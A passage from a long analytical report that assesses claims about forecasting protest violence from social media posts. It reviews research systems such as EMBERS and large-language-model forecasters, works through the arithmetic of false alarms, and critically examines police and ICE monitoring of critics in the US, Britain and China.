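| Li and colleagues | Positive and negative sentiment | Violence and weapons | Sentiment preceded both; weapons preceded negative tweets | 10 to 15 minutes |

Posts are useful for forecasting only if they change early enough and in a consistent direction. The Proud Boys messages and the comments on event pages come closest, and could give police time to plan. But the studies of them measured grievance, solidarity and contact between opponents. None of the later studies in the table scored posts for moral language and compared the scores with offline violence. For moral language, claim 3 still depends on evidence from Baltimore, where the outcome was arrests.

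The later studies suggest that a better test would also measure who is posting. Online support for Black Lives Matter preceded calmer protests in 2020, while pride within the group preceded violence by the Proud Boys, although both kinds of post express loyalty. The difference may be due to who was posting. The Proud Boys already had a record of street fights, whereas support for Black Lives Matter came from a much broader public. A citywide count of moral posts can't distinguish a group like the Proud Boys from residents who want to keep their hospital.

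### Violence that grows out of encounters

Other researchers look for the origins of violence in face-to-face interactions. Busher, Ebner and colleagues (2025), in *The relational dynamics of violence escalation and inhibition during far-right protest waves*, studied four series of protests: Dover in 2015–2016, Sunderland in 2016–2018, Charlottesville in 2016–2017 and Chemnitz, Germany, in 2018. They traced how interactions between far-right protesters, counter-protesters, police and others led towards violence or away from it.

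On this account, participants' attitudes when they set out do not determine what happens. Suppose the hospital march attracts a rival group. The two crowds could be equally furious online whether stewards keep them on opposite sides of the square or a blocked street pushes them together. A scuffle might spread, or older marchers might pull those fighting apart. Posts written beforehand can record the crowds' anger but not a steward's decision on the day. Busher and colleagues stress that researchers need to study what prevents violence as well as what produces it.

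Busher and colleagues also argue that encounters are part of relationships that develop from one protest to the next, so a clash can shape how the groups behave when they next meet. They distinguish settings where a far-right movement is marginalised from settings where it is emboldened, and argue that these can lead to violence by different routes. The same angry post might therefore be much less useful for forecasting violence in one town than in another.

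Four cases can show how violence developed, but not how often each process leads to violence or how much it matters compared with the others. All four involve the far right, and a protest over a hospital might develop differently. The theory is also so flexible that someone who knows a protest turned violent can usually find an encounter that went wrong, but identifying that encounter the day before is much harder.

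Some of the quantitative results fit this account as well as they fit a theory about language. The arguments on Facebook pages could come from hostility left over from earlier clashes. The link between peaceful Proud Boys marches and violence four weeks later could arise because relations with opponents worsened each time the two sides met, and the solidarity messages could be a by-product of this.

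Both explanations could be partly right. Rival groups were present at all of Gallacher's events, yet online contact still distinguished the violent events from the peaceful ones. This suggests that posts may carry some information beyond the fact that opponents will meet. To find out how much, researchers would need to record both the posts and the encounters at the same protests, including how close the groups came and who made the first move. Li and colleagues had footage that might have allowed this for January 6, but they used it to measure only violence and weapons.

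## Forecasting unseen protests: accuracy and false alarms

The studies of Baltimore, the Proud Boys and the Capitol attack looked for patterns in past events, and the researchers did not test their models on new ones. Claim 4, that moral language can usefully forecast unseen protests, needs such a test.

People who talk about predicting protest may mean any of four tasks, which get harder down the table.

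| Task | Question about the hospital march |
|---|---|
| Detection | Is a march going on now? |
| Protest forecasting | Will people march on Saturday? |
| Violence forecasting | Will Saturday's march turn violent? |
| Person forecasting | Which marcher will throw a stone? |

Good detection results are not evidence that a system can forecast, and a system that forecasts marches well may be useless for telling violent marches from peaceful ones.

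### Detecting a protest under way

Software has recognised protests in images well for nearly a decade. Won, Steinert-Threlkeld and Joo (2017), in *Protest Activity Detection and Perceived Violence Estimation from Social Media Images*, trained a neural network on pictures from Twitter and the web. Of their 40,764 images, 11,659 showed protests, and many of the others were chosen because they could be mistaken for protests, such as crowds in stadiums. On images not used in training, the network's AUC was 0.969, close to the maximum of 1.

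The network also estimated how violent a protest looked. Its scores correlated at 0.90 with scores derived from online workers' choices of the more violent picture in each pair. Perceived violence correlated with the presence of fire (0.57) and of police or troops (0.37) in a picture. Because the score measures appearance, a line of riot police in front of a calm crowd would probably raise it.

A commander could use such a tool to follow events across a city, but it would not help before a protest starts, when there are no pictures.

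### Forecasting that a protest will take place

Organisers who want thousands of people to come have to announce the time and place. *Can forests make protests safer?* (Zbaraski, 2022), a master's thesis on Black Lives Matter protests, cites an estimate by the developers of one forecasting system that about 75% of protests are planned. Much of protest forecasting therefore consists of finding the announcements. Software searches for words such as "march", uses the publication date to work out what "next Saturday" means, and extracts the place.

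In *Planned Event Forecasting using Future Mentions and Related Entity Extraction*, Shukla and Sanghvi (2025) searched 26,219 articles published by Indian news sites in early 2017 for announcements of protests. The word "strike" also matched articles about military strikes, so they added a filter based on each article's topic. After filtering, 85% of the articles the system picked were relevant, and it found 69.5% of all the relevant articles. It was less accurate at identifying the people, places and dates connected with each protest, where precision and recall (the share of real cases that a system finds) were both about 64%. The researchers compared these results with human labels but never checked whether the announced protests took place, so the figures measure only how well the system extracts information from news articles, which is one necessary part of forecasting.

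The best-documented working system is EMBERS, which a team centred on Virginia Tech built with support from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It began issuing forecasts in November 2012 and covered ten Latin American countries. Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, explain that it ran several models side by side:

- one looked for announcements of protests in news and social media
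- one learned new keywords from Twitter, such as those about a toilet paper shortage that brought Venezuelans out in 2014
- one combined the volume of news and posts with food prices, exchange rates and other figures
- one followed how calls to mobilise spread on Twitter
- one assumed that protests would continue as in the past.

None of them scored moral language.

Each alert gave a date, a city, the group that would protest and the reason. Analysts at MITRE, a non-profit contractor, compiled a monthly list of protests from newspapers, and the alerts were scored against it independently of the developers. Each of the four details earned up to one point, so the maximum quality score was 4. The table gives the results after one, two and three years.

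| | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | IARPA's target for month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average lead time | 3.89 days | 7.54 days | 9.76 days | 7 days |
| Average quality score | 2.57 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

These forecasts were made before the outcome was known, and they are good, but two of the measures are more lenient than they look. Lead time is measured to the day a newspaper reported the protest, not the day it happened, so police would have had somewhat less warning than the table suggests. For precision, an alert counted as correct if the scorers could match it to a protest on the list, even when some of its details were wrong.

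Results also differed between countries, which averages do not show. In *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (2014), an earlier paper on the system, country quality scores ranged from 2.59 to 3.39 and lead times from about 6 to 12 days.

Muthiah and colleagues compared EMBERS with a simple baseline that issued alerts at the rate of the past three months. In 2013 EMBERS produced almost twice as many alerts that were right in every detail. It also caught more of the surprising protests, which the team defined as sudden departures from the pattern of the past three months. Much of this advantage probably came from protest announcements. During the Brazilian protests of June 2013, which began over bus fares, about 68% of the alerts came from the model that searched for such announcements.

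Social media helped less with early warning than the proposal assumes, and news sources gave earlier notice. When the team ran EMBERS on social media alone, the average lead time fell by 55%. Without social media, lead time rose by 30%, but the system caught fewer protests, with recall falling by 33%.

Some failures had mundane causes, such as trouble reading dates. EMBERS forecast nationwide protests in Mexico for 1 December 2014 but missed which cities would take part and how large the protests would be, because people on Twitter were writing the date as "#1Dmx", which the software could not read. A few months later it badly underestimated huge protests in Brazil, because the developers had switched to a new tool for reading dates and had translated its Spanish rules into Portuguese.

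Kallus (2014), in *Predicting Crowd Behavior with Big Public Data*, used a similar approach in 18 countries, including Egypt, Greece and India. The data came from Recorded Future, which scanned more than 300,000 news sites, blogs and social media sources. Kallus tried to forecast "significant" protests, meaning those with unusually heavy news coverage for the country, over the next three days. The model was trained on 26 months of data and tested on four months of unseen data. It correctly predicted 75.5% of the significant protests, and correctly predicted no significant protest in 69.3% of the other periods. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two, was 72.4%. Predicting that the next three days would be like today scored 60.4%, and guessing scores 50%.

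Tweets that mentioned a future date were especially useful to Kallus's model. Ingmar Weber and colleagues found something similar in Egyptian tweets from the Arab Spring, according to Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti (2026) in *From Seasonality to Semantics*. More posts that explicitly looked ahead to a protest were associated with more protest, but a general rise in political talk, such as posts condemning the hospital's closure, was not. A detector of moral language would miss an announcement like "Saturday, ten o'clock, outside the town hall."

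### Conflict forecasts in use today

The best-known public forecasting systems predict war more than protest. ACLED's *CAST methodology* describes a tool that forecasts the number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in each province in the world for each of the next six four-week periods. The tool uses past protests and riots as inputs but does not forecast them.

VIEWS, another system, forecasts deaths in armed conflict. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), 13 teams entered 23 models in a VIEWS competition to forecast the year from July 2024. The organisers compared the models with simple rules, listed in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024). One always forecasts zero deaths, one repeats the last observed figure, and one uses the past 12 months as the range of likely outcomes. The comparison is useful because conflict tends to continue where it already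 exists, and a complicated model may learn little more than that.

*The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example from the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. The VIEWS model predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 map squares, but only seven squares had that many, so at least 12 of the warnings were wrong. Its forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. A rival model, which looks for similar patterns in the past, predicted more than seven deaths in eight squares.

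A police force could not use either system for the hospital march. Forecasts for a province over four weeks are far too coarse, and armed conflict has different causes from a scuffle outside a town hall.

### Language models as forecasters

A large language model can read news about a planned march and estimate the chance of trouble without special training. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reviews how well such models forecast events in general. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In a test from summer 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.133, the median forecast of members of the public scored 0.121, and a group of expert forecasters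 scored 0.096. Newer models did better than older ones.

Lee and colleagues also explain why some early studies overrated the models. Researchers had asked about events from before the end of the model's training data, or had let it search the web and find articles written after the events. Tests on famous protests can have the same flaw. The outcome of the Baltimore protests of April 2015, for example, is already in a model's training data, so a fair test needs protests that happened after its training.

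The results for conflict are weaker. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B whether deaths in a country over the next 30 days would exceed the recent level by more than 30%. The answer was yes in 132 of the 660 test cases, which came from 22 countries. Nemkova scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect answers. Answering yes every time would score 0.333, the same as GPT-4o. Llama scored 0.374, and a simple statistical model that used eleven facts about recent violence scored 0.402.

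The language models' predictions seemed to depend on the country rather than the month. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from countries that get little English-language news coverage, such as Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from heavily covered countries, so it missed the escalation in Israel in October 2023.

The comparison was not quite fair, since the language models got only the country's name and the dates while the statistical model got recent figures. But when Nemkova gave the language models the trend in violent events over the previous three months, their scores fell to 0.168 for GPT-4o and 0.252 for Llama. In *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025), retrieved evidence more than halved GPT-4's average error in forecasting deaths in Israel but increased it in Somalia. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Much stronger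 ones have appeared since and may use evidence better, so these scores are not an upper limit.

A study of roadblocks in Bolivia comes closest to testing the forecasting proposal, because it measures what text adds to a record of past events. Protesters there blocked main roads on about 40% of days. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti used a language model to turn newspaper headlines into numerical summaries, then combined these with a model of seasonal patterns in past roadblocks. They tested the combined model on 1,762 days between 2021 and 2026, training it for each day only on earlier data.

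Headlines alone were about as good as guessing, but adding them to the seasonal model improved its next-day Brier score from 0.247 to 0.220. This gain is smaller than it sounds, since forecasting a 40% chance every day would have scored 0.24. SARIMA, a standard statistical model that used only the record of past roadblocks, scored 0.223. It was better than the combined model at ranking days by risk, with an AUC of 0.704 against 0.677 one day ahead and 0.606 against 0.578 seven days ahead.

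Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti still prefer the combined model because its probabilities are more trustworthy, which is a good reason for a haulage company deciding whether to reroute a lorry. But the headlines may have helped partly by reporting that roads were already blocked, information that was directly available to SARIMA but not to the seasonal model. The moral tweets in Baltimore may have helped in the same way.

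### Forecasting that a protest will turn violent

EMBERS sometimes forecast violence. One alert predicted a violent protest in Caracas on 18 February 2014 by business people angry about economic policy. The alert's summary mentioned days of clashes and three deaths on 12 February, so a newspaper reader would also have expected trouble. Muthiah and colleagues write that EMBERS correctly forecast that Venezuela's protests that year would turn violent, but they do not report how often its forecasts of violence were right overall.

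Kallus gave the model a rating of violent language in news reports, calculated from a list of phrases, but did not separately test how much this rating improved the predictions. The model predicted heavy news coverage, which a huge peaceful march can also attract. Kallus describes signs that a June 2013 protest in Beirut, where one person died, might turn violent, but these signs come from articles picked out after the event.

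In a thesis, Zbaraski tried to distinguish violent protests from peaceful ones using tweets. The protests came from ACLED's records of Black Lives Matter protests in the United States in 2020 and 2021. For each one, Zbaraski collected tweets that mentioned the place and were posted from three days before the protest through the day itself, keeping those with words or hashtags related to the movement. Software then extracted emotions such as anger and fear, the topics people discussed, and whether a tweet described peaceful or violent action. Zbaraski trained a machine-learning model on about 70% of 184 protests and used it to classify the remaining 55.

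| Information used | Protests classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Emotions only | 55% |
| Topics only | 60% |
| Descriptions of peaceful or violent action only | 64% |
| All three | 87% |

The emotion scores, the closest measure here of moral outrage, were less accurate than calling every protest violent, which would have been right 58% of the time (32 of 55). The 87% is much higher, but there are several reasons to distrust it. Tweets from the day of the protest could describe violence that had already begun. Zbaraski also split the protests at random rather than by date. Many were in the same few states, so tweets about the same city on the same days may have ended up in both the training and test data. When Zbaraski asked the model to distinguish four kinds of protest, including those where police used excessive force, it was right 26% of the time, about the same as guessing.

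No published study appears to have tested how much adding moral language improves forecasts of violence at unseen protests, which is the central gap in the evidence for the proposal. Studies that tested forecasts on new cases measured other things.

A proper test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers would fit one model to what police can easily know, such as the date, the expected size, the organisers' record, and whether opponents have announced a counter-protest. A second model would add the total number of posts, and a third would also add the number of moral posts. All three would forecast violence at later protests in other cities. If the third model did no better than the second, moral language would have added nothing to the forecast.

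The simple model might be hard to beat. Zbaraski summarises a 2020 study by Brandon Ives and Jacob Lewis, who found that protests were more likely to turn violent soon after repression and when nobody had organised them. This is a problem for systems like EMBERS, which are best at forecasting organised protests, since those are less likely to turn violent.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

If 50 of 1,000 protests turn violent, a system that catches 80% of the violent ones and wrongly flags 10% of the others will raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. Its precision will be 40 out of 135, or about 30%. If the base rate falls to 10 in 1,000, the same system will raise 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones, and its precision will be about 7.5%.

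In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of violent protests the system catches and f the share of other protests it wrongly flags,

precision = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

Real base rates depend on how researchers count violence. The table applies the same imaginary system (80% caught, 10% wrongly flagged) to the ACLED figures in Zbaraski's thesis. ACLED counts a demonstration as violent when the demonstrators themselves are violent, for instance by throwing rocks or destroying property. Excessive force means violence against peaceful protesters that causes or could cause serious injury.

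| What counts as a violent protest | Violent protests | Base rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riots, all US protests | 472 of 17,118 | 2.8% | 378 | 1,665 | 18% |
| Violent demonstrations, Black Lives Matter | 339 of 5,901 | 5.7% | 271 | 556 | 33% |
| The same, plus excessive force against protesters | 398 of 5,901 | 6.7% | 318 | 550 | 37% |
| The same, plus other interventions against protesters | 668 of 5,901 | 11.3% | 534 | 523 | 51% |

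The first row is the least certain, because the thesis elsewhere gives a much larger total for US events. The third row comes closest to the definition of protest violence used here, which includes violence by police. The last row would make the system look best, mainly because it counts police intervention as violence. A police force that measured precision this way could raise it by breaking up more protests.

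All of these rows are for a better system than anyone has demonstrated. Kallus's model wrongly flagged about 31% of uneventful periods, and significant protests occurred in about 6% of periods overall. At those rates, the model would raise 45 correct alarms and 288 false ones over 1,000 periods, a precision of about 14%. Always predicting "same as today" would raise 16 correct alarms and 59 false ones. Its precision is higher, about 22%, but it misses nearly three-quarters of the significant protests.

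Zbaraski's 87% accuracy would also be lower where violent protests are rarer. The test set had 32 violent protests and 23 peaceful ones because Zbaraski deliberately picked similar numbers of each. The model caught all the violent protests but also flagged 7 of the peaceful ones. If it did as well on all 339 violent demonstrations and 5,233 peaceful protests in the ACLED records, it would raise about 1,590 false alarms, fewer than one in five of its alarms would be right, and its accuracy would fall to 71%. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare events, because software that called every protest peaceful would be right 94% of the time without identifying any violent ones.

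Suppose a system catches 80% of violent protests, and violence is as common as it was in the Black Lives Matter protests. For half of its warnings to be correct, it can wrongly flag at most 4.9% of nonviolent protests. For nine in ten to be correct, it can wrongly flag at most about 0.5%.

A system that checks the posts every hour, as in the hospital example, also has many chances to raise a false alarm before a march. If the chance is 1% each hour and the hours are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the last 48 hours is about 38%. The true figure would be lower, because one angry evening affects several hours, so they are not really independent. But a police force that bought the system because of its hourly error rate could still be surprised by how often it raised an alarm.

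False alarms can do harm even if police never act on them. According to *Twitter Reveals* (2018), a study of forecasting protests from tweets, a forecast of a protest that does not happen alarms the public and the news media and makes people feel unsafe.

### What larger models can and cannot change

Larger models may well reduce some of these errors, since they could interpret dates like "#1Dmx" and process an organiser's whole history in seconds. The remaining problems have more to do with the events than with the software.

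Violent protests are rare, so forecasting models have few examples to learn from. The Black Lives Matter protests were among the largest in American history, and ACLED recorded 339 violent demonstrations among them in two years, spread over the whole country. Most cities probably had a handful or none. Lee and colleagues add that each event happens only once. If a march had a 20% chance of violence and stayed peaceful, the record shows only that it was peaceful, and a model needs many similar marches to learn that the chance was 20%. A language model can draw on accounts of other protests in its training data, which helps, but researchers still need to test its forecasts against enough violent protests to know whether they are accurate.

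The labels are also unreliable, because datasets define violent protest differently and rely on journalists' reports. Nemkova points out that ACLED undercounts events in places with little media access. A violent protest that no newspaper reported enters the training data as peaceful or not at all, and a larger model will reproduce these errors more closely.

Movements and platforms also change. The review *Using Social Media to Predict the Future* (2017) warns that researchers had trained some models on periods of heavy unrest, and that it was unclear whether these would work in everyday use. In Bolivia, roadblocks occurred on about 40% of days over the whole study but on 30.7% of days in its last year, during which a new government came to power and raised petrol prices by 163%. A model based on the earlier rate would have forecast too many roadblocks. People may also change how they post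 once they know that police are counting their posts.

Violence is hardest to forecast when its cause does not exist yet. Muthiah and colleagues sort protests by whether their cause and their timing are known in advance. Planned protests are the easiest to forecast. Spontaneous ones have a known cause, such as anger about corruption, but start only after a trigger, such as a video of police brutality. EMBERS forecast the spread of the Brazilian protests in 2013 but missed their start. In Mexico in 2014, police fired on students after a peaceful protest, an event no earlier post could have reported, and many of the demonstrations that followed were violent.

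The same limit applies to a single march. Suppose that on Thursday the hospital march has a 15% chance of turning violent, because the outcome depends on whether a rival group finds out about it and on what one police commander decides on Saturday afternoon. Even a forecaster who knew everything that could be known on Thursday would put the chance at 15%. If police treated that forecast as an alarm, they would have an 85% chance of being wrong, and a better model could not change this.

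Forecasting which people will be violent has the same limits, and the base rates are much lower. EMBERS, Kallus's model and the Baltimore study all forecast events or totals, so their results are not evidence that anyone can identify violent individuals. Suppose again that 20 of 5,000 marchers will throw stones, and that software flags 80% of them and 10% of the other marchers. It would flag 16 stone-throwers and 498 peaceful marchers, so about 97% of the people flagged would be peaceful.

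### Weak signals and cheap responses

The best reply to this is that police and city officials only need to be right often enough to justify their response, which may be less than half the time. If a response costs C and would prevent harm worth H when a protest turns violent, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of violence is above C/H.

If it costs £400 to send two medics to a march, and having them at a violent one would prevent £5,000 of harm, sending them makes sense when the chance of violence is above 8%. At the Black Lives Matter base rate of 5.7%, a city with no other information should not send medics to every march. With the imaginary system from the table, the chance of violence is 33% at a flagged march and 1.3% at an unflagged one. The city would send medics to 14% of the marches and reach 80% of the violent ones. Two-thirds of the alarms would be false, and each false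 alarm would send two medics to a march without violence, at a cost of £400.

Some users of forecasts already choose between missing fewer protests and having fewer false alarms. Muthiah and colleagues found that some analysts set EMBERS to catch as many protests as possible and sorted through the alerts themselves, while others wanted few alerts that were nearly always right. In the Bolivian study, a low alarm threshold caught 78% of roadblocks, and 51% of the alarms were correct. A high threshold raised that share to 66% but caught only 20% of roadblocks. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti suggest the high threshold for expensive decisions such as rerouting heavy cargo.

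The same arithmetic counts against forceful responses, so the cost of a false alarm depends on who receives it. If a riot squad costs £20,000 to deploy and would prevent £30,000 of harm when violence occurs, the chance of violence has to be above about 67% to justify sending it. The chance at a flagged march is far lower. The squad's arrival could also start the trouble, making the forecast partly self-fulfilling.

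The argument also holds only if the signal has some predictive value, however weak. The 80% and 10% in these examples are assumptions, and nobody has measured the equivalent figures for moral language. In the study of Facebook posts about Black Lives Matter, support for the movement was followed by less property damage, so a count of moral posts might send the medics to the wrong marches. A coordinator could instead send them wherever a rival group has announced a counter-protest or the last march ended in clashes. Checking this takes a few minutes of reading and doesn't require surveillance of the whole city's posts. To justify the count, researchers would have to show that it finds violent marches that these checks miss.

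## Police, agencies and companies that monitor protest

Claim 5 is that authorities who are warned a march may turn violent will act in ways that reduce harm. The warning doesn't prevent violence by itself, and the authorities' options range from sending two medics to arresting people before they leave home.

### What a warning could justify

In ordinary preparation, police, hospitals and the city respond to a forecast of violence by changing their own plans, and the marchers can still do everything they meant to do. Preemptive policing means acting against people or gatherings because of an expected offence, before anyone has committed one. The difference matters most when the forecast is wrong. If the march is peaceful, a city that sent medics loses some money, but an organiser whom police arrested beforehand loses her freedom and misses the protest.

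The table applies six responses to the hospital march. It uses the same assumption as the previous section's hypothetical system, that a third of warnings are right. No one has shown that warnings based on counts of moral posts are right that often.

| Response to Thursday's alert | Who pays for a false alarm | What the forecast could justify |
|---|---|---|
| Two extra medics | The city | Enough on its own, because the cost is low |
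| A changed route | Marchers, who may lose their place outside the council offices | Not enough unless police also know where trouble would start |
| An unannounced visit to the organiser's home | The organiser and her family | Very little, since the forecast is about a crowd and a phone call could get the same information |
| A watch list of marchers | Everyone on the list, perhaps for years | Nothing without evidence about each person |
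| A ban | Everyone who would have marched | Very little, even if the forecast were perfect |
| Arrests before the march | The people arrested | Nothing without evidence that each of them plans an offence |

Even with accurate forecasts, banning a march can keep far more peaceful people than violent ones off the streets. Suppose police ban 100 marches of 5,000 people after warnings, and 33 of the marches would have turned violent, with 20 stone-throwers at each. The bans would keep 660 stone-throwers off the streets along with 499,340 other people, or about 757 for each stone-thrower. If every warning were right, the bans would still stop 249 peaceful people for each stone-thrower. These figures also assume that everyone obeys the ban. People who turn up anyway will have no stewards and no agreed route.

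A count of moral posts also doesn't show what is likely to cause violence, and a commander needs to know that to choose a response. Medics are useful whatever the cause. Changing the route helps if a rival group is waiting along it, but does little to stop 20 marchers who intend to break windows wherever they are.

### Police bulletins about lawful critics

American police often share warnings through fusion centres, offices where state and local forces exchange intelligence with federal agencies. In December 2025 the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion centre inside the Philadelphia Police Department, circulated a bulletin about threats to AI data centres. Sledge and Biddle (2026) reported its contents the following June in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech and peaceful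 assembly.

The analysts wrote that violent extremists were probably interested in attacking data centres in the region. They had gathered news stories, a journal article, federal intelligence reports and social media posts. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could ...* (2026), users of a local blog and other sites had discussed burning centres down or visiting them with explosives. The analysts admitted they had no specific information about plans to attack a nearby centre, and rated their confidence as "medium".

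One of the flagged posts was a meme whose writer felt "morally obligated to sabotage" AI data centres. That is moral language in the sense used here, but a person picked it out, and neither newspaper describes any scoring software. The Intercept found copies of the meme elsewhere that were not about any particular site. In the comments beneath the Philadelphia copy, however, people had named a proposed Amazon data centre as a possible target.

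The weakest part of the bulletin is its list of signs that the threat is growing. Besides small acts of vandalism, the list includes calls for boycotts and protests, more disruptive First Amendment activity and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills". According to a Gallup poll that The Intercept cites, seven in ten Americans oppose having a data centre nearby. Even if every future attacker held that opinion, someone who holds it would be only about 1.4 times (1 ÷ 0.7) as likely to be an attacker as a randomly chosen American. A chance of one in a million would rise to about one in 700,000.

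Sergeant Eric Gripp, a police spokesman, told the Inquirer that such assessments provide "situational awareness" and do not treat lawful speech as criminal conduct. He would not say whether police were still following the debate over data centres. Neither newspaper reports that the bulletin led to an arrest or prevented an attack.

Bot Mutiny's *Orange County Fusion Center Warned Police to Watch Anti-Flock Council Meetings* (2026) summarizes 404 Media's reporting on a July 2026 bulletin from the fusion centre in Orange County, California. In it, analysts told police that extremists might see council meetings about Flock surveillance cameras as a target. They asked officers to look out for "emotional confrontations" between residents and officials, and listed chanting and refusing to give up the podium among the possible safety risks, but wrote that they had found no specific and credible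 threats. The centre says it reports on protected activity only to keep demonstrators and the public safe. It is not known whether any force acted on the bulletin.

### ICE and its online critics

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), has gone much further, and its contract comes closest to the forecasting proposal. The Christian Science Monitor and the Investigations Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, described the contract in *Inside ICE's plan to monitor 'all social media activities'*, published on 1 December 2026.

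YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) describes a May 2025 work statement in which ICE asked for a contractor to watch nine platforms in real time, including Facebook, X and Reddit. The contractor was to rate posts about ICE as positive, neutral or negative, report negative references every day, and track a user's emotions, topics and posting frequency over days, weeks or months. In September 2025 ICE gave the work to Amivero, a Virginia company, in an order worth up to $8.19 million over three years.

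In an undated statement of objectives, apparently an earlier draft, ICE asked the contractor to find people who had made threats, and also people whose language might lead to violence against the agency and had "reached a level of concern", which it did not define. It wanted psychological profiles, face recognition and the text of deleted messages. Daily reports were to include the number of threats and the "total number of negative references to ICE", a figure that would rise after any unpopular raid.

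The documents are better evidence of what ICE wanted than of what Amivero delivers. The draft also lists Vine and StumbleUpon among the sites to watch, and both had closed by 2018, so somebody probably copied part of it from an older contract. In an August 2025 privacy assessment, ICE wrote that its tools search for threat-based keywords. Such a search is narrower than monitoring all activity and could not produce a full count of criticism. Either the contractor collects more than the assessment suggests, or the daily figure leaves out most negative posts.

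ICE's actions against its critics are better documented. YAC News, drawing on a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that contractors compile files on the people they flag, including their date of birth, workplace, Social Security number and criminal record where they can find them. Talking Points Memo's *REVEALED* (2026) adds that DHS has used subpoenas to try to identify anonymous posters, with mixed success. *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June two agents handed a written warning to a New York content creator while she was working at a polling station. She had posted the name of the ICE agent who shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. DHS later alleged that she had published his home address, which she denies, and prosecutors have not charged her.

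In another case, federal officials acknowledged that agents had followed a New York man to his house, the airport and a hotel. According to Joffe-Block (2026), in *DHS defends investigating agency critics and giving them warning notices*, the agents wanted to question him about a critical email he had sent to the former head of ICE. The agency did not need monitoring software to find him because he had written to it himself, but the case shows how agents may respond once they have identified a critic.

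DHS denies that it is trying to suppress speech. It says its investigations concern threats against officers and the publication of their personal details, and that death threats have risen by 8,000% since Donald Trump returned to office. According to YAC News, the department withheld the annual count behind that percentage when asked. The percentage would be the same for a rise from 2 threats to 162 as for one from 200 to 16,200. If the true figures are large, ICE has good reason to look for threats, although that would not justify counting complaints. Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) told the Monitor that ICE appears to use the threats as an excuse to pursue people who say things it dislikes.

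Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025) reports that ICE has a five-year, $5.7 million contract for Zignal Labs, an AI monitoring platform that the Pentagon and the Israeli military also use. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026) records that ICE also bought Tangles, which can match faces, put accounts on a watch list and score the sentiment of a chosen person's posts. Wilkins's *Advocates Sue Trump Administration Over Secret Dossiers on ICE Watchers* (2026) reports that campaigners sued in July 2026 over files they say DHS keeps on people who document ICE operations.

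Whom police and agencies treat as dangerous also depends on orders from political leaders. In September 2025 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, on domestic terrorism and political violence. Defending Rights & Dissent argues in *Can the FBI Spy on the First Amendment?* (2026) that the memorandum treats left-wing political speech as a precursor to terrorism. Patel (2026) argues in *Co-opting Local Police to Suppress Dissent* that it turns the cooperation between federal and local police that grew after the 11 September 2001 attacks against the president's opponents. Both sources are from civil liberties advocates, and the administration presents its policy as a response to real violence. But whoever holds office would have access to a forecasting tool, and could use a label like "negative towards ICE" either to respond to violence or to target opponents.

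### Britain, China and Russia

British police have used a watch list and have arrested people before a protest, and neither required software that scored words. The European Court of Human Rights described the watch list in its 2019 judgment in *Catt v the United Kingdom*. John Catt, a peace campaigner in his eighties when he began his case, had no criminal record. Officers had noted his presence at protests outside an arms factory in Brighton, and sometimes that he had sketched there. The police defended the records as a way to understand a campaign in which some other people had committed offences, though nobody had suggested that Catt would commit any.

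On 6 May 2023, the day of King Charles's coronation, the Metropolitan Police arrested six members of Republic, a group that wants an elected head of state, as they unloaded placards. Officers thought the straps around the placards were equipment for "locking on", or fastening oneself to people or objects. Republic had discussed its plans with the police for months. The force held the six until late that night, took no further action and expressed regret. Sir Mark Rowley, its commissioner, defended the operation, citing intelligence that protesters planned to throw paint and frighten the horses with rape alarms. Police also held an Australian royalist for about 13 hours because she had stood near some climate protesters.

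Even if Rowley's intelligence was right, it concerned somebody's plan to disrupt the procession and was not evidence against these seven people. A forecast based on posts from a whole city would be even less specific.

In China, police forecast protest to stop it, whether or not they expect violence. The New York Times investigation *"An Invisible Cage"* (Mozur, Xiao and Liu, 2022) describes software that police in Tianjin bought in 2020 from Hikvision, a maker of surveillance cameras, to predict protests. The software collects data on petitioners, who take complaints about local officials to higher authorities, and scores how likely each one is to travel to Beijing. Local officials want to prevent these trips because they find them embarrassing. Hikvision declined to comment on the system. Chinese authorities commonly defend such measures as "maintaining stability".

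Perfectly accurate forecasts would make matters worse for a petitioner in Tianjin, since police could intercept more people. Claim 5 depends on the authority wanting to prevent harm to people, which the software cannot ensure. A state can also intercept people using cameras and a list of names. Reuters reported in 2023 that Moscow police had used face recognition in the metro to detain people on their way to protests.

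### Vendors that sold protest monitoring

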